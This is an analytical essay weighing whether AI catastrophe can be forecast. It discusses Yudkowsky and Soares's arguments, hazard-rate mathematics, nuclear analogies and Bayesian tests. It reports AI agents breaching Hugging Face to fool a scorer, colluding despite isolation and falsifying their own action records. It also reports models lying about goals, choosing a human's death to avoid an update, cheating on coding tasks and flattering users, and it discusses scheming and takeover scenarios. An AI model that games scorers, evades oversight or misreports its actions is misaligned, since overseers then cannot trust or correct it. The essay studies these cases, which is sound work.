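Chess is relevant only to the last of the three claims. If someone gives each claim a 90% probability, assuming the ones before it are true, the probability that all three are true is about 73%. That is alarming, but far less certain than the prediction about the ice cube. To reach 95%, the three probabilities have to average a little over 98%.

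People can also overdo this kind of multiplication. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who puts his own estimate of an AI catastrophe below 25%, thinks that people who chain uncertain steps together will find it hard to get the risk of the worst outcome in the next decade below 5% or 10%. There may also be more than one way to complete a step. Quirk notes that a superintelligence would have many routes to victory and would need only one. If there were ten routes, each with an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 89%. But the routes might not be independent. For example, if new technology takes years of slow experiments to develop, every route that needs new technology becomes harder.

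### Goals and speed

Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim about goals with the analogy between training and evolution, which on its own is too weak to show that the goals would be deadly. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* objects that the analogy points the wrong way. If nobody could have predicted that humans would sell ice cream instead of sugared bear fat, it should follow that nobody can predict what an AI system will value, including whether it will value something harmful. (The post nevertheless considers it likely that AI would kill or disempower everyone unless people specifically designed it not to.)

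The book's answer is the lottery analogy again. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares think that only a vanishingly small share of the drives that training could produce are compatible with human flourishing. On this view, nobody can say which goal a system will get, but it will almost certainly be a bad one. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the prediction is still hard to make. A lottery ticket is almost certain to lose only if the draw favours no ticket, and developers are trying hard to steer training towards good goals.

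Another doubt is whether a superintelligence must have long-term goals at all. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Introduction* that they wrote the book to cover their entire core argument, but The Argument's reviewer complains of having to reconstruct half of it. The reviewer says the book hardly argues for the premise that nobody could soon build a system that is superintelligent at answering questions and wants nothing else. Many people who disagree with the book imagine something like this, a much better version of ChatGPT.

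*The Problem*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published before the book came out, replies to this doubt. It argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. A system that has to finish a large project in an unpredictable world must notice obstacles, change its plans and persist, much as Stockfish does when an opponent spoils its attack. To such a system, a person who wants to switch it off would be another obstacle.

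This is partly right, and companies do want systems that persist. But Stockfish persists only within the game. It doesn't try to obtain a faster computer or incapacitate its opponent, and it stops when the game ends. Persistence at a task would lead to a lasting conflict with humanity only if the system looked for help outside that task. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026 did look outside, so this assumption is no longer pure speculation. However, they were still trying to do well on a test, and their behaviour doesn't show whether a more capable system would pursue any goal after the test was over.

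The speed of AI progress matters because it determines how many chances people get to make AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it could do both. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work on the first try after it. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) doubts that the change will be so abrupt. If systems improve gradually, people could use each generation to make the next one safer, and use cheap, fast models to monitor more powerful ones for signs of plotting.

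Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their online supplement that a system people can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill them. They compare this to testing a spacecraft on Earth, which doesn't show that it will survive near Mars. They also deny that AI systems could do the safety research for us, because a system able to do it would already be too dangerous to trust and people couldn't tell a right solution from a wrong one. Adler is half convinced. He says that if engineers plan to catch a misaligned system early and shut it down, the plan for catching it has to work the first time. But he feels it should be possible to add some safety this way, though he wouldn't want to bet on it when so much is at stake.

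The Mars comparison is a good reason to distrust tests, but it doesn't show that failure is certain, since engineers have landed spacecraft on Mars after testing on Earth, some at the first attempt. The gap is so dangerous in the book because it comes suddenly. In the story told in the middle chapters, an AI system called Sable becomes far more capable when its makers use a new technique to run it on all their processors at once. Alexander objects that this invention turns a gradual story, in which many competing systems improve over years, into one where a single system suddenly goes from safe to dangerous. He says that if Yudkowsky and Soares think the technique is likely, they should have argued for it, because this is where they disagree with nearly everyone else.

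They would probably reply that the story is only an illustration. They say that the details of a takeover are a hard call, and Quirk worries that readers who find holes in Sable's plan will think they have refuted the thesis. Kraus finds several, noting that Sable might have struggled if its makers had been more cautious about warning signs and guarded its weights better, or if biological laboratories had tightened their security. Any one of these would change only the path. But Alexander's complaint is about the pace, which bears on whether humanity gets one chance or many, and that does affect the outcome.

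The argument also depends on what happens before superintelligence, because the easy call applies only if somebody builds it with something like current techniques and understanding. Kraus expects visible disruption on the way, such as lost jobs and AI-assisted attacks, and thinks it could alarm the public enough to bring about regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks", a claim that Kraus says would take another book to assess. The longer it takes to reach superintelligence, the less likely people are to build it with current methods, and so the less useful the conditional forecast is for predicting what will happen.

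MIRI's own estimate suggests that the outcome is not so easy to predict. Its research leaders put the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. By the Elo formula, an expected score of 90% corresponds to a lead of about 380 points, and a player rated that much lower still sometimes draws or wins. Yudkowsky, at least, sounds surer. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

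Yudkowsky and Soares' fallback position is that even readers who can't judge the argument should see that it is "not an easy call that everything is going to be fine". Quirk finds this persuasive, and I agree. But it is a much weaker claim than the title's, since someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can accept it. Quirk and Adler both think that a small probability is enough to justify stopping, which may be right but has nothing to do with whether the outcome is known.

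### Risks that add up

Quirk writes in the review that people who expected nuclear war to destroy everything within decades were right about the dangers and "wrong about humanity's ability to decide not to die". Many of those people argued, without needing an analogy with chess or ice, that any risk which stays above zero for long enough becomes a near-certainty.

The mathematics is short. Let *h* be the *hazard rate*, the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − *h*. If the rate is the same every year, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*, and so

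P(catastrophe within *n* years) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

A hazard rate *h* of 0.1% a year gives a probability of catastrophe of about 10% over a century, 63% over a thousand years and more than 99.99% over ten thousand. However small *h* is, the probability approaches 100% over time. A forecaster using this formula doesn't have to know who will start the war or why.

Catastrophe is certain in the long run only if the annual rate does not fall too quickly. Suppose the rate starts at 1%, ten times as high as before, and halves every decade. The chance of catastrophe is then 9.6% over the first ten years, 14% over twenty, and about 18% over a century or any longer period. This second world is more dangerous than the first in the near future, but it will most likely never have a catastrophe.

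Even if the yearly rate of catastrophe keeps falling, the chance of surviving for ever can be zero. Suppose the rate is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving *n* years is then 99 / (99 + *n*), which is about 50% after a century and 9% after a thousand years, and keeps shrinking towards zero. Surviving for ever has a nonzero chance only if the yearly rates, added together without end, have a finite sum. The sum is finite if the rate halves every decade, but not if it falls as slowly as in this example.

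### Snow's certainty

The British novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist and spent twenty years as a government official, made a famous version of this argument in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a 1960 speech to American scientists. He said governments could either agree to restrict nuclear weapons, beginning with a ban on tests, and accept some risk, or make no agreement. The second course, he said, "is not a risk but a certainty". The arms race would speed up and other countries would join in. China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off".

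Quoting only the last line turns Snow's conditional forecast into an unconditional one. He said what would happen if there was no agreement on tests, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing everywhere except underground. So history did not test the forecast as he stated it. But the agreement was only partial, the two great powers went on building weapons, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964. The several other states in his forecast did not follow within the six years, and by the end of 1970 no nuclear weapon had gone off in war or by accident since Nagasaki.

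Snow had no grounds for certainty, even if his condition were met. He said that scientists knew "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough states made enough of these weapons, some would blow up through accident, folly or madness. This is hard to deny because it gives no date and doesn't define "enough". But he also said it would happen within ten years. A steady annual risk has to be about 37% to reach 99% over ten years. An annual risk of 1% would still be frightening, but it adds up to under 10% over the same period.

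Snow may have been thinking of the number of weapons as well as the number of years. Suppose there are 10,000 weapons, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding by accident in any year. The chance that at least one explodes within a decade is about 63%. If each weapon's chance is 1 in 10 million instead, it is about 1%. Small chances add up in the same way in both cases, but Snow gave no evidence about which number was closer to the truth. He could have learned that only from engineers and military officers, not from mathematics.

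Twenty years later, in his farewell address as president, Jimmy Carter warned that it was "now only a matter of time" before madness or miscalculation let nuclear weapons loose (quoted in Humphry 1982). The warning gives no date, so it avoids Snow's mistake. It also fits any hazard rate that never falls too far, whether the war comes next year or in the year 5000.

### What would show that the rate is falling

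Humanity has gone 81 years since Nagasaki without a nuclear war. If the annual risk had been a constant 10%, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 5,000, so a rate that high is hard to believe. The chance would have been 44% at a constant 1% and 92% at a constant 0.1%, so the record favours the lower of these two rates by only about two to one. If the risk had started at 1% and halved every decade, the chance would have been about 82%. That is less than twice the chance at a constant 1%, yet war will probably never come if the risk keeps halving and almost certainly will if it stays at 1%.

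People who say that the risk is falling need evidence besides survival, and the best evidence would be about causes. In the 1960s the United States began fitting coded locks to some of its nuclear weapons, and Washington and Moscow set up a direct line so that their leaders could communicate in a crisis. Each change removed or weakened a known way for a war to start. If investigators listed each decade's near-disasters and their causes, and found that the same cause seldom appeared again once it had been dealt with, that would be a reason to think the rate had fallen. Airlines have a record of this sort. Investigators study each crash, manufacturers and airlines act on the findings, and fatal accidents per flight have fallen greatly since the 1950s.

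Aviation investigators could learn from crashes, but no one would be left to investigate an existential catastrophe, so we have to learn from near misses. These are easy to miscount because governments keep some of them secret, and a rise in the number may only mean that people are watching more closely. A lower rate of risk today also doesn't show that the rate will keep falling, since a new kind of weapon or a new nuclear power can raise it again. The cumulative risk stays well below certainty only if safety improvements outpace new dangers more or less permanently.

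A forecaster who is unsure which of these worlds we are in can weight each by its probability. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the hazard rate will stay at 0.1% a year for ever and an 80% chance that it will start at 1% a year and halve every decade. Over unlimited time, catastrophe is certain in the first case and has an 18% chance in the second. The overall probability of catastrophe is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 18%, or about 35%. Someone who says that catastrophe is only a matter of time must therefore be nearly certain that the danger will never fade.

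### The urn and the minefield

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the argument about beads in an urn, applies the same reasoning to inventions instead of years. Its conclusion holds only while the world remains in what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", with limited policing, no effective global government, and motives so varied that some people would use a destructive weapon if they could. He asks readers to imagine that physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. He thinks it was luck that bombs turned out to need rare materials and large factories.

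This adds to Snow's argument by naming conditions that keep the hazard high. It also makes the risk depend on the number of draws from the urn, so slower invention would delay catastrophe, which it wouldn't do if the risk simply came with each passing year. But the argument needs a black bead in the urn, and nobody can check whether there is one. If someone gives a 30% credence to the idea that no invention can destroy civilisation by default, the long-run probability of drawing such an invention can't go above 70%, however many draws there are. Bostrom's home-made bomb is a conceivable black bead, but physics happens to exclude it. Engineered viruses are a better candidate, since nothing known rules them out and biologists keep making the techniques cheaper.

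Yudkowsky and Soares make this type of argument in addition to the one about chess. In a passage that Adler quotes, they call AI development a minefield, where people keep taking steps they guess won't kill them, "until finally one step does". Quirk's list of easy calls includes the claim that humanity will not survive if it keeps climbing the AI ladder. Neither claim requires knowing which step will be fatal.

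In a real minefield, though, a soldier who crosses one metre safely learns very little about the next. Kraus proposes that AI developers can learn from each generation how to make the next one safer. The total risk could then level off, as it does in the urn when each white bead makes the next draw less dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the reverse. They think the early steps carry little danger, but that beyond the gap a system will kill everyone at the first mistake. The total risk depends on which view is closer to how AI will develop, so both sides have to argue for their view before they can use the formula.

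## Whether a forecast of AI catastrophe can be tested in advance

Waiting for a catastrophe is a poor way to find out whether AI development will cause one. Observations of existing systems could help sooner if pessimists and optimists expect different things from those systems. In November 2025, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no such test. They admit it would be unreasonable to demand an example of an unfriendly superintelligence. But they think a forecast about future systems is credible only if it follows from a theory supported by evidence, and that a theory of training with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable".

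The critics also object that Yudkowsky and Soares, who were writing about alignment well before language models existed, did not foresee these models or predict that AI with today's skill in language and reasoning would be easy to make friendly. When it did prove easy, the critics say, the two said their theory had been compatible with that outcome all along.

The critics have a commercial interest in the dispute because they run Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate "all valuable work in the economy". In the comments on a forum copy of *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, one reader said this made it hard to believe the essay was written in good faith. Barnett answered that he had publicly criticised arguments for AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. Another reader pointed out that MIRI depends on donors who fear AI. These interests are a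 reason to check both sides' claims, but they aren't evidence about what can be learned about future AI systems from current ones.

### Three meanings of "unfalsifiable"

The charge could mean any of three things, and they are not equally damaging.

- *Untestable in principle.* No possible observation would count against the claim. This is not true of the book's thesis, which people would refute by surviving a superintelligence built by present methods. "AI will destroy us some day" comes closer, because no finite wait can refute it.
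- *Untestable before the event.* Something could refute the claim, but only when it is too late to be useful. The book's thesis, taken alone, is like this. So is the claim that an all-out nuclear war would kill billions, yet few people hold that against it, because they know what single bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- *No different from its rival so far.* Two theories give the same probability to everything anyone has observed up to now. This is a relation between theories, so if the evidence to date can't count against pessimism, it can't count in favour of optimism either.

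Barnett and his co-authors mostly seem to mean that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts nothing distinctive about present AI systems. But they also use present systems as evidence against it. They write that the theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, yet millions of people talk to these systems every day and rarely if ever do. If the theory does predict this, it is testable and has failed a test. They could argue that the theory was wrong as first stated and became empty as its defenders revised it. That charge is coherent, but it requires earlier statements that later ones contradict, and their essay quotes none.

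### Endpoints and what comes before them

Yudkowsky usually answers that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it, which is the idea behind his and Soares's "easy calls". For example, scientists can say something useful about the climate of 2100, though nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead.

The reply is that a climate forecast for 2100 also implies something about 2040 and 2070, and people would rightly distrust one that didn't. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes will find it next month, even if she doesn't know its colour. The theory of radioactive decay also makes predictions that can be tested early, although decay looks like a good example for Yudkowsky. Nobody can say when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is less than one in a billion billion. The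 same theory implies that about half of a large sample will decay in the first minute, which anyone with a detector can check.

It seems fair to ask pessimists for some predictions about the years before superintelligence, but not for every prediction a critic might want. Someone can have good reason to expect a disaster without knowing when it will happen or which company will cause it.

A pessimist might say that AI catastrophe would give no early signs, because the danger appears only once a system is strong enough to win. That could be true, and the lack of early evidence would then be unfortunate but not a flaw in the pessimist's reasoning. But someone who believes this can't cite early signs as support, so they need a tested theory or a very good argument to justify a high credence in catastrophe. The arguments from counting goals and from evolution are not good enough to justify one.

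Yudkowsky and Soares do make a prediction of sorts about where researchers could look for evidence. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to their book, they write that a system that wants to help and a system with odd drives that happen to make it helpful will behave alike in ordinary use. To tell them apart, researchers have to see how they behave in strange and high-pressure situations.

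### How much an observation counts

The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how much more probable it is if one theory is true than if its rival is. To update a credence, one multiplies the odds by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose someone has 30% credence in the pessimists' theory and 70% in the optimists', or odds of 3 to 7. Researchers then observe something that had a probability of 0.9 under the pessimists' theory and 0.6 under the optimists'. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, so the odds become 4.5 to 7, and credence in the pessimists' theory rises to 4.5/11.5, or 39%. If the probability under the optimists' theory had been only 0.1, the ratio would have been 9, the odds 27 to 7, and the new credence 79%.

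Pessimists gave the observation a probability of 0.9 in both cases, so they are equally justified in saying they expected it. How much it should change anyone's view depends on how much it should surprise optimists.

An observation can support a theory only if its absence would have counted against it, so a theory that fits every result gains no support from any of them. If researchers look for what the pessimists expected and don't find it, the credence drops from 30% to about 10% in the first case and to below 5% in the second.

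Bad behaviour by AI systems can, however, raise credence in the pessimists' view by more than good behaviour lowers it. Suppose a kind of serious misbehaviour has a 20% chance of appearing in a given year if the pessimists are right and a 2% chance if they are wrong. A 30% credence that they are right would rise to 81% if the misbehaviour appeared that year and fall to 26% if it didn't. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently treat bad behaviour as strong evidence for their view and good behaviour as weak evidence against it, but they can't treat good behaviour as no evidence at all. If each year were an independent test, five years without the misbehaviour would lower the credence to about 13%.

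Much also depends on the starting credence, as one of the critics' examples shows. If a colleague brings home-made cookies to the office, the cookies are consistent with both generosity and a plan to poison everyone. Nobody worries, and the critics think people should be equally relaxed about friendly AI systems. But people are calm about the cookies because they know how rarely colleagues poison each other. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence, so the critics' comparison assumes the low starting credence that pessimists dispute.

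The method works only if both sides write down their probabilities before the event. They didn't do this for the incidents of 2025 and 2026, so anyone who wants to use those incidents now has to reconstruct what each side expected, and will be tempted to favor their own side.

### "Alien" or "human-like" misbehaviour

The supplement lists six cases from 2025 or thereabouts:

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals and left itself secret notes.
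- In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models chose to let a human die, or at least acted out the choice, to avoid an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became absurdly flattering after an update.
- Several chatbots encouraged users' delusions.

Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases match what their theory of "alien drives" predicts, and not what one would expect if making AI nice were easy. Barnett and his co-authors reply that every case is distinctly human, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare.

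The two sides compare the alien theory with different rivals. Suppose a list like this had a probability of 0.9 if AI systems have alien drives, 0.9 if they have human-like drives, and 0.3 if developers can easily make them nice. The list would then triple the odds of alien drives against easy niceness but leave the odds between alien and human-like drives unchanged. So Yudkowsky and Soares can be right that the list is bad news for the companies even if their critics are right that it doesn't show anything alien.

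The supplement separately mentions some behaviour that is harder to call human. Conversations between two models can drift into gibberish, and GPT-5 wrote bad prose that other models judged delightful. A Claude model playing Minecraft kept walling other players into a small box to protect them. S.K., who answered the critics' essay point by point, adds the fascination with spirals that several chatbots developed. The essay doesn't discuss the gibberish, the prose or the box. But a strange habit doesn't necessarily reflect a strange goal, and a model may produce gibberish simply because its training never covered long conversations with another model.

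It is also unclear how much the forecast depends on whether AI motives are alien or human-like. S.K. points out that if AI systems have human drives, aligning them may be no easier than it would have been to stop Germans from embracing Nazism. Carlsmith suggests in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that systems with alien motives might still be reliable enough to use. He is more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, though he too finds it extremely dangerous to depend on such motives in systems smarter than people. So the question matters less to the forecast than the attention it gets suggests. It would be more useful to predict which failures will disappear as developers work on them and which will come back in the next model.

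### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. That month, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking in Hugging Face's data for the answers to their cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave a different account in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which they carried out for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had given them about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned.

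By the time of the attack, the agents had found a general way to work out the answers. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained each answer in the intended way. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the scorer so that they could fool it. Although developers had meant to keep them isolated, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some sacrificed their own chance of passing so that others could learn. They joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified part of the account of their own actions, apparently as small trials. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a separate summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

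Before the agents cheated, Yudkowsky and Soares had written that a system can know its behaviour is harmful and do it anyway, and the agents' reasoning fits that well. But their critics had also named "reward hacking", getting a good score by means the developers did not intend, among the most plausible future risks. The cheating alone therefore does little to distinguish the two theories.

Neither the supplement nor the critics' essay, however, had forecast the scale or the teamwork. Cotra, one of the investigators, had not forecast them either. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she lists five things she had wrong when she started, including the number of agents, their readiness to help each other and their motive, which she had assumed was to get the answers. She now thinks the incident was far worse than any publicly documented before it.

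If the agents had been trying to survive or to gain lasting power, that would have been strong evidence for the pessimists' theory. Trying to fool a scorer is less distinctive of that theory. Some agents ended their own runs early to help the group, which counts against the simplest version of instrumental convergence, in which each system protects itself. However, an agent whose aim is for the cheat to work could still sacrifice itself for that aim. Someone who gives the pessimists' theory a 30% probability, and thinks such a large and persistent effort is twice as probable if the theory is true as if it is false, should raise that probability to 46%, but should leave it at 30% if the effort is equally probable either way.

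Optimists can point out that many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were running under reduced safeguards and that the main one was for internal research only. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also claims that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the attack. All this makes a similar attack by a public chatbot less likely. But impossible tasks and weak supervision also create the kind of strange, high-pressure situation in which Yudkowsky and Soares had told people to look.

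Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave out both questions, though the answers would help more than anything in the report to decide between the theories. The evidence would favour the optimists if training had accidentally rewarded cheating and the behaviour vanished once developers stopped rewarding it, and the pessimists if it returned in a new form after each correction. METR has asked companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

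Cotra has made a forecast that people can check. At the end of August 2026, she wrote that within six months the most advanced agents will probably be *capable* of setting up a hidden, lasting operation of their own inside an AI company. If researchers test the best agents in early 2027 and find them nowhere near this, she was wrong. If the agents can do it, her fear of a takeover becomes more credible, though a test of ability won't show whether they would try.

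### A shelved model and automated safety research

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, linked the decision to internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority. Pessimists had said that models don't end up with the aims developers train for, and optimists had said that developers would find problems by testing and then respond. Both can cite the episode as support. The test result is evidence about training. The decision to hold the model back shows how one company responded, which makes it a little more likely that people will avoid building something deadly but is almost no evidence about what would happen if they did build it.

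Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers (AI systems that carry out research) had mitigated alignment failures. This is some evidence for the optimists, since Yudkowsky and Soares had denied beforehand that AI could do the necessary safety research. It is limited evidence because people can measure whether a known failure has gone away, so some success of this kind was likely even if the pessimists are right. If the result had a probability of 0.9 on the optimists' theory and 0.6 on the pessimists', it should lower a 30% credence in pessimism to 22%. A harder test would be to hide a fault in a model and see whether automated researchers find and repair it without a hint.

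### One try

All these observations concern systems that people could still stop. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a gap separates these from later systems, on which safety methods must work on the first try. An earlier list of reasons for pessimism, *AGI Ruin*, says that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses cases from engineering and war to argue that a project can include many survivable mistakes and still allow only one attempt overall. NASA's Viking 1 lander worked on Mars for six years and could receive new software by radio, so its engineers seemed to have a way to correct mistakes. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another message. France built the Maginot Line with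 the lessons of the First World War in mind, but in 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, where the French expected any attack to be slow. French soldiers could learn from many lost skirmishes, but France couldn't try again after losing the campaign.

Barnett and his co-authors, like Kraus, doubt that there will be a sharp line between "before" and "after". They write that nobody could easily switch off Microsoft, yet it can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people can observe what goes wrong and correct it. They say OpenAI already made its language models much more controllable this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5, by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them, without any single discovery that solved alignment.

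In one sense the "one try" claim is nearly a truism, because if any AI system is ever able to overpower humanity, some system will be the first. But that system may differ only slightly from the one before it, and the smaller the difference, the more informative tests on the earlier system are. Viking 1 and the Maginot Line show that careful people can fail at a first attempt, but not how often they do.

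Even with gradual progress, a scheming AI has a reason to behave well only while it would lose a conflict with humanity, so its behaviour could change once it could win. S.K. notes that no known model could survive without people, so a plot to kill everyone would gain it nothing, and the absence of such plots is unsurprising. The good behaviour of weak systems is therefore little evidence about whether they are scheming, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

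There may still be some warning before the change. In the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a defender of the "one try" claim concedes that a system with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expects more powerful systems to come later. People would learn a great deal from a failed attempt. Time also helps, and a commenter on MIRI's essay *The Problem* estimates that three years of work with nearly human-level systems would make a takeover look about a third as likely.

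Time to correct problems helps only if people use it, and OpenAI's record in 2026 is discouraging. The behaviour behind the July attack had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. So there was a middle stage of the kind the critics describe, when people could have noticed the problems, but the company did not correct them in time to prevent the attack. This is one case, and OpenAI has since announced closer monitoring, but it is evidence against assuming that people will correct a mistake when they have the chance.

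Researchers could test part of the "one try" claim on systems that already exist. They could record how many safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next without adjustment. Suppose gradualists predict that each method has a 95% chance of carrying over, pessimists predict 70%, and 19 out of 20 carry over. If the methods succeed or fail independently, that result favours the gradualists by about 55 to 1. But the test covers only small steps between systems that people can control, so it would be much weaker evidence about the step to a system they can't.

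## How probabilities of catastrophe are produced

Updating a credence requires a starting figure, and the worked examples about AI behaviour used an invented 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that people who publish real figures have a good source for them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that a forecaster can try to justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: induction from past cases, deduction from a model, or personal judgement. They don't mind such forecasts as an academic exercise, but they object to governments relying on them.

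### Induction, deduction and judgement

Insurers use induction to estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the accident records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Someone has to decide which drivers count as similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these is evidence about whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. That seems right for the question as a whole, but a reference class can still help with part of it. The history of arms treaties, for example, is some guide to whether states could agree on a ban.

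Deducing a probability requires a reliable model. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel and that the only thing left to chance is which bust contains it. Astronomers can make a similar deduction about real asteroids. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often a huge one will come. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how much energy would raise enough dust to end farming worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of the computing power that human-level AI would need, usually based on the assumption that it would need about as much as a brain. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people would stay in control.

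The remaining method is judgement, whose results Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster who relies on judgement still needs evidence or a theory, but doesn't have to explain it. They cite a forecasting tournament in which the AI experts' median estimate of extinction by AI was about eight times that of the experienced forecasters. Averaging many people's answers doesn't help if they share biases. Someone who believes that AI can change the world is more likely to become an AI researcher, and someone who worries about extinction is more likely to take up forecasting it. These are good reasons to suspect that the figures are too high, but Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out the reasons why forecasters might go too low, so readers can't tell from their list whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

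Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record can't support an unexplained estimate of extinction risk, because skill at calling elections is no evidence of skill at estimating that risk, just as it would be no evidence of skill at estimating the chance of an alien landing. They add that exaggerating very small risks barely worsens a forecaster's score, and conclude that nobody can detect this kind of exaggeration. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the other forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

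That goes too far, because their example hides the rare events among many ordinary ones. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If the figures were right, the chance of this would be only about 5%, so they were probably too high. But nobody has 300 events that resemble extinction by AI.

### What people lose without numbers

People who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader commented on their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would raise it. They also use a number when they want to be clear. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe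 at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which puts their limit near 0.015%, a figure readers could not have guessed from the word "optimistic".

Stating probabilities as numbers also makes contradictions easier to notice. Suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. She also thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will black out a whole country. If that happened, she says, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times her first estimate. The contradiction would have been hard to notice if she had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worrying" instead.

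So there is a good case for stating a credence as a number, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint, that officials see an exact figure and assume a method produced it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to supply a method is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, who then worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy, assigned a probability to each of his six premises about the period to 2070, assuming that the earlier premises were true. The method falls somewhere between deduction and judgement, because the conclusion follows from the premises by arithmetic but the probability of each premise is a guess.

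| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that all so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| *Possibility:* people can build and afford AI systems that are powerful, make plans and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| *Incentives:* there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| *Alignment difficulty:* safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
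| *Power-seeking:* some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| *Disempowerment:* the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| *Catastrophe:* this is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new figures for the separate premises.

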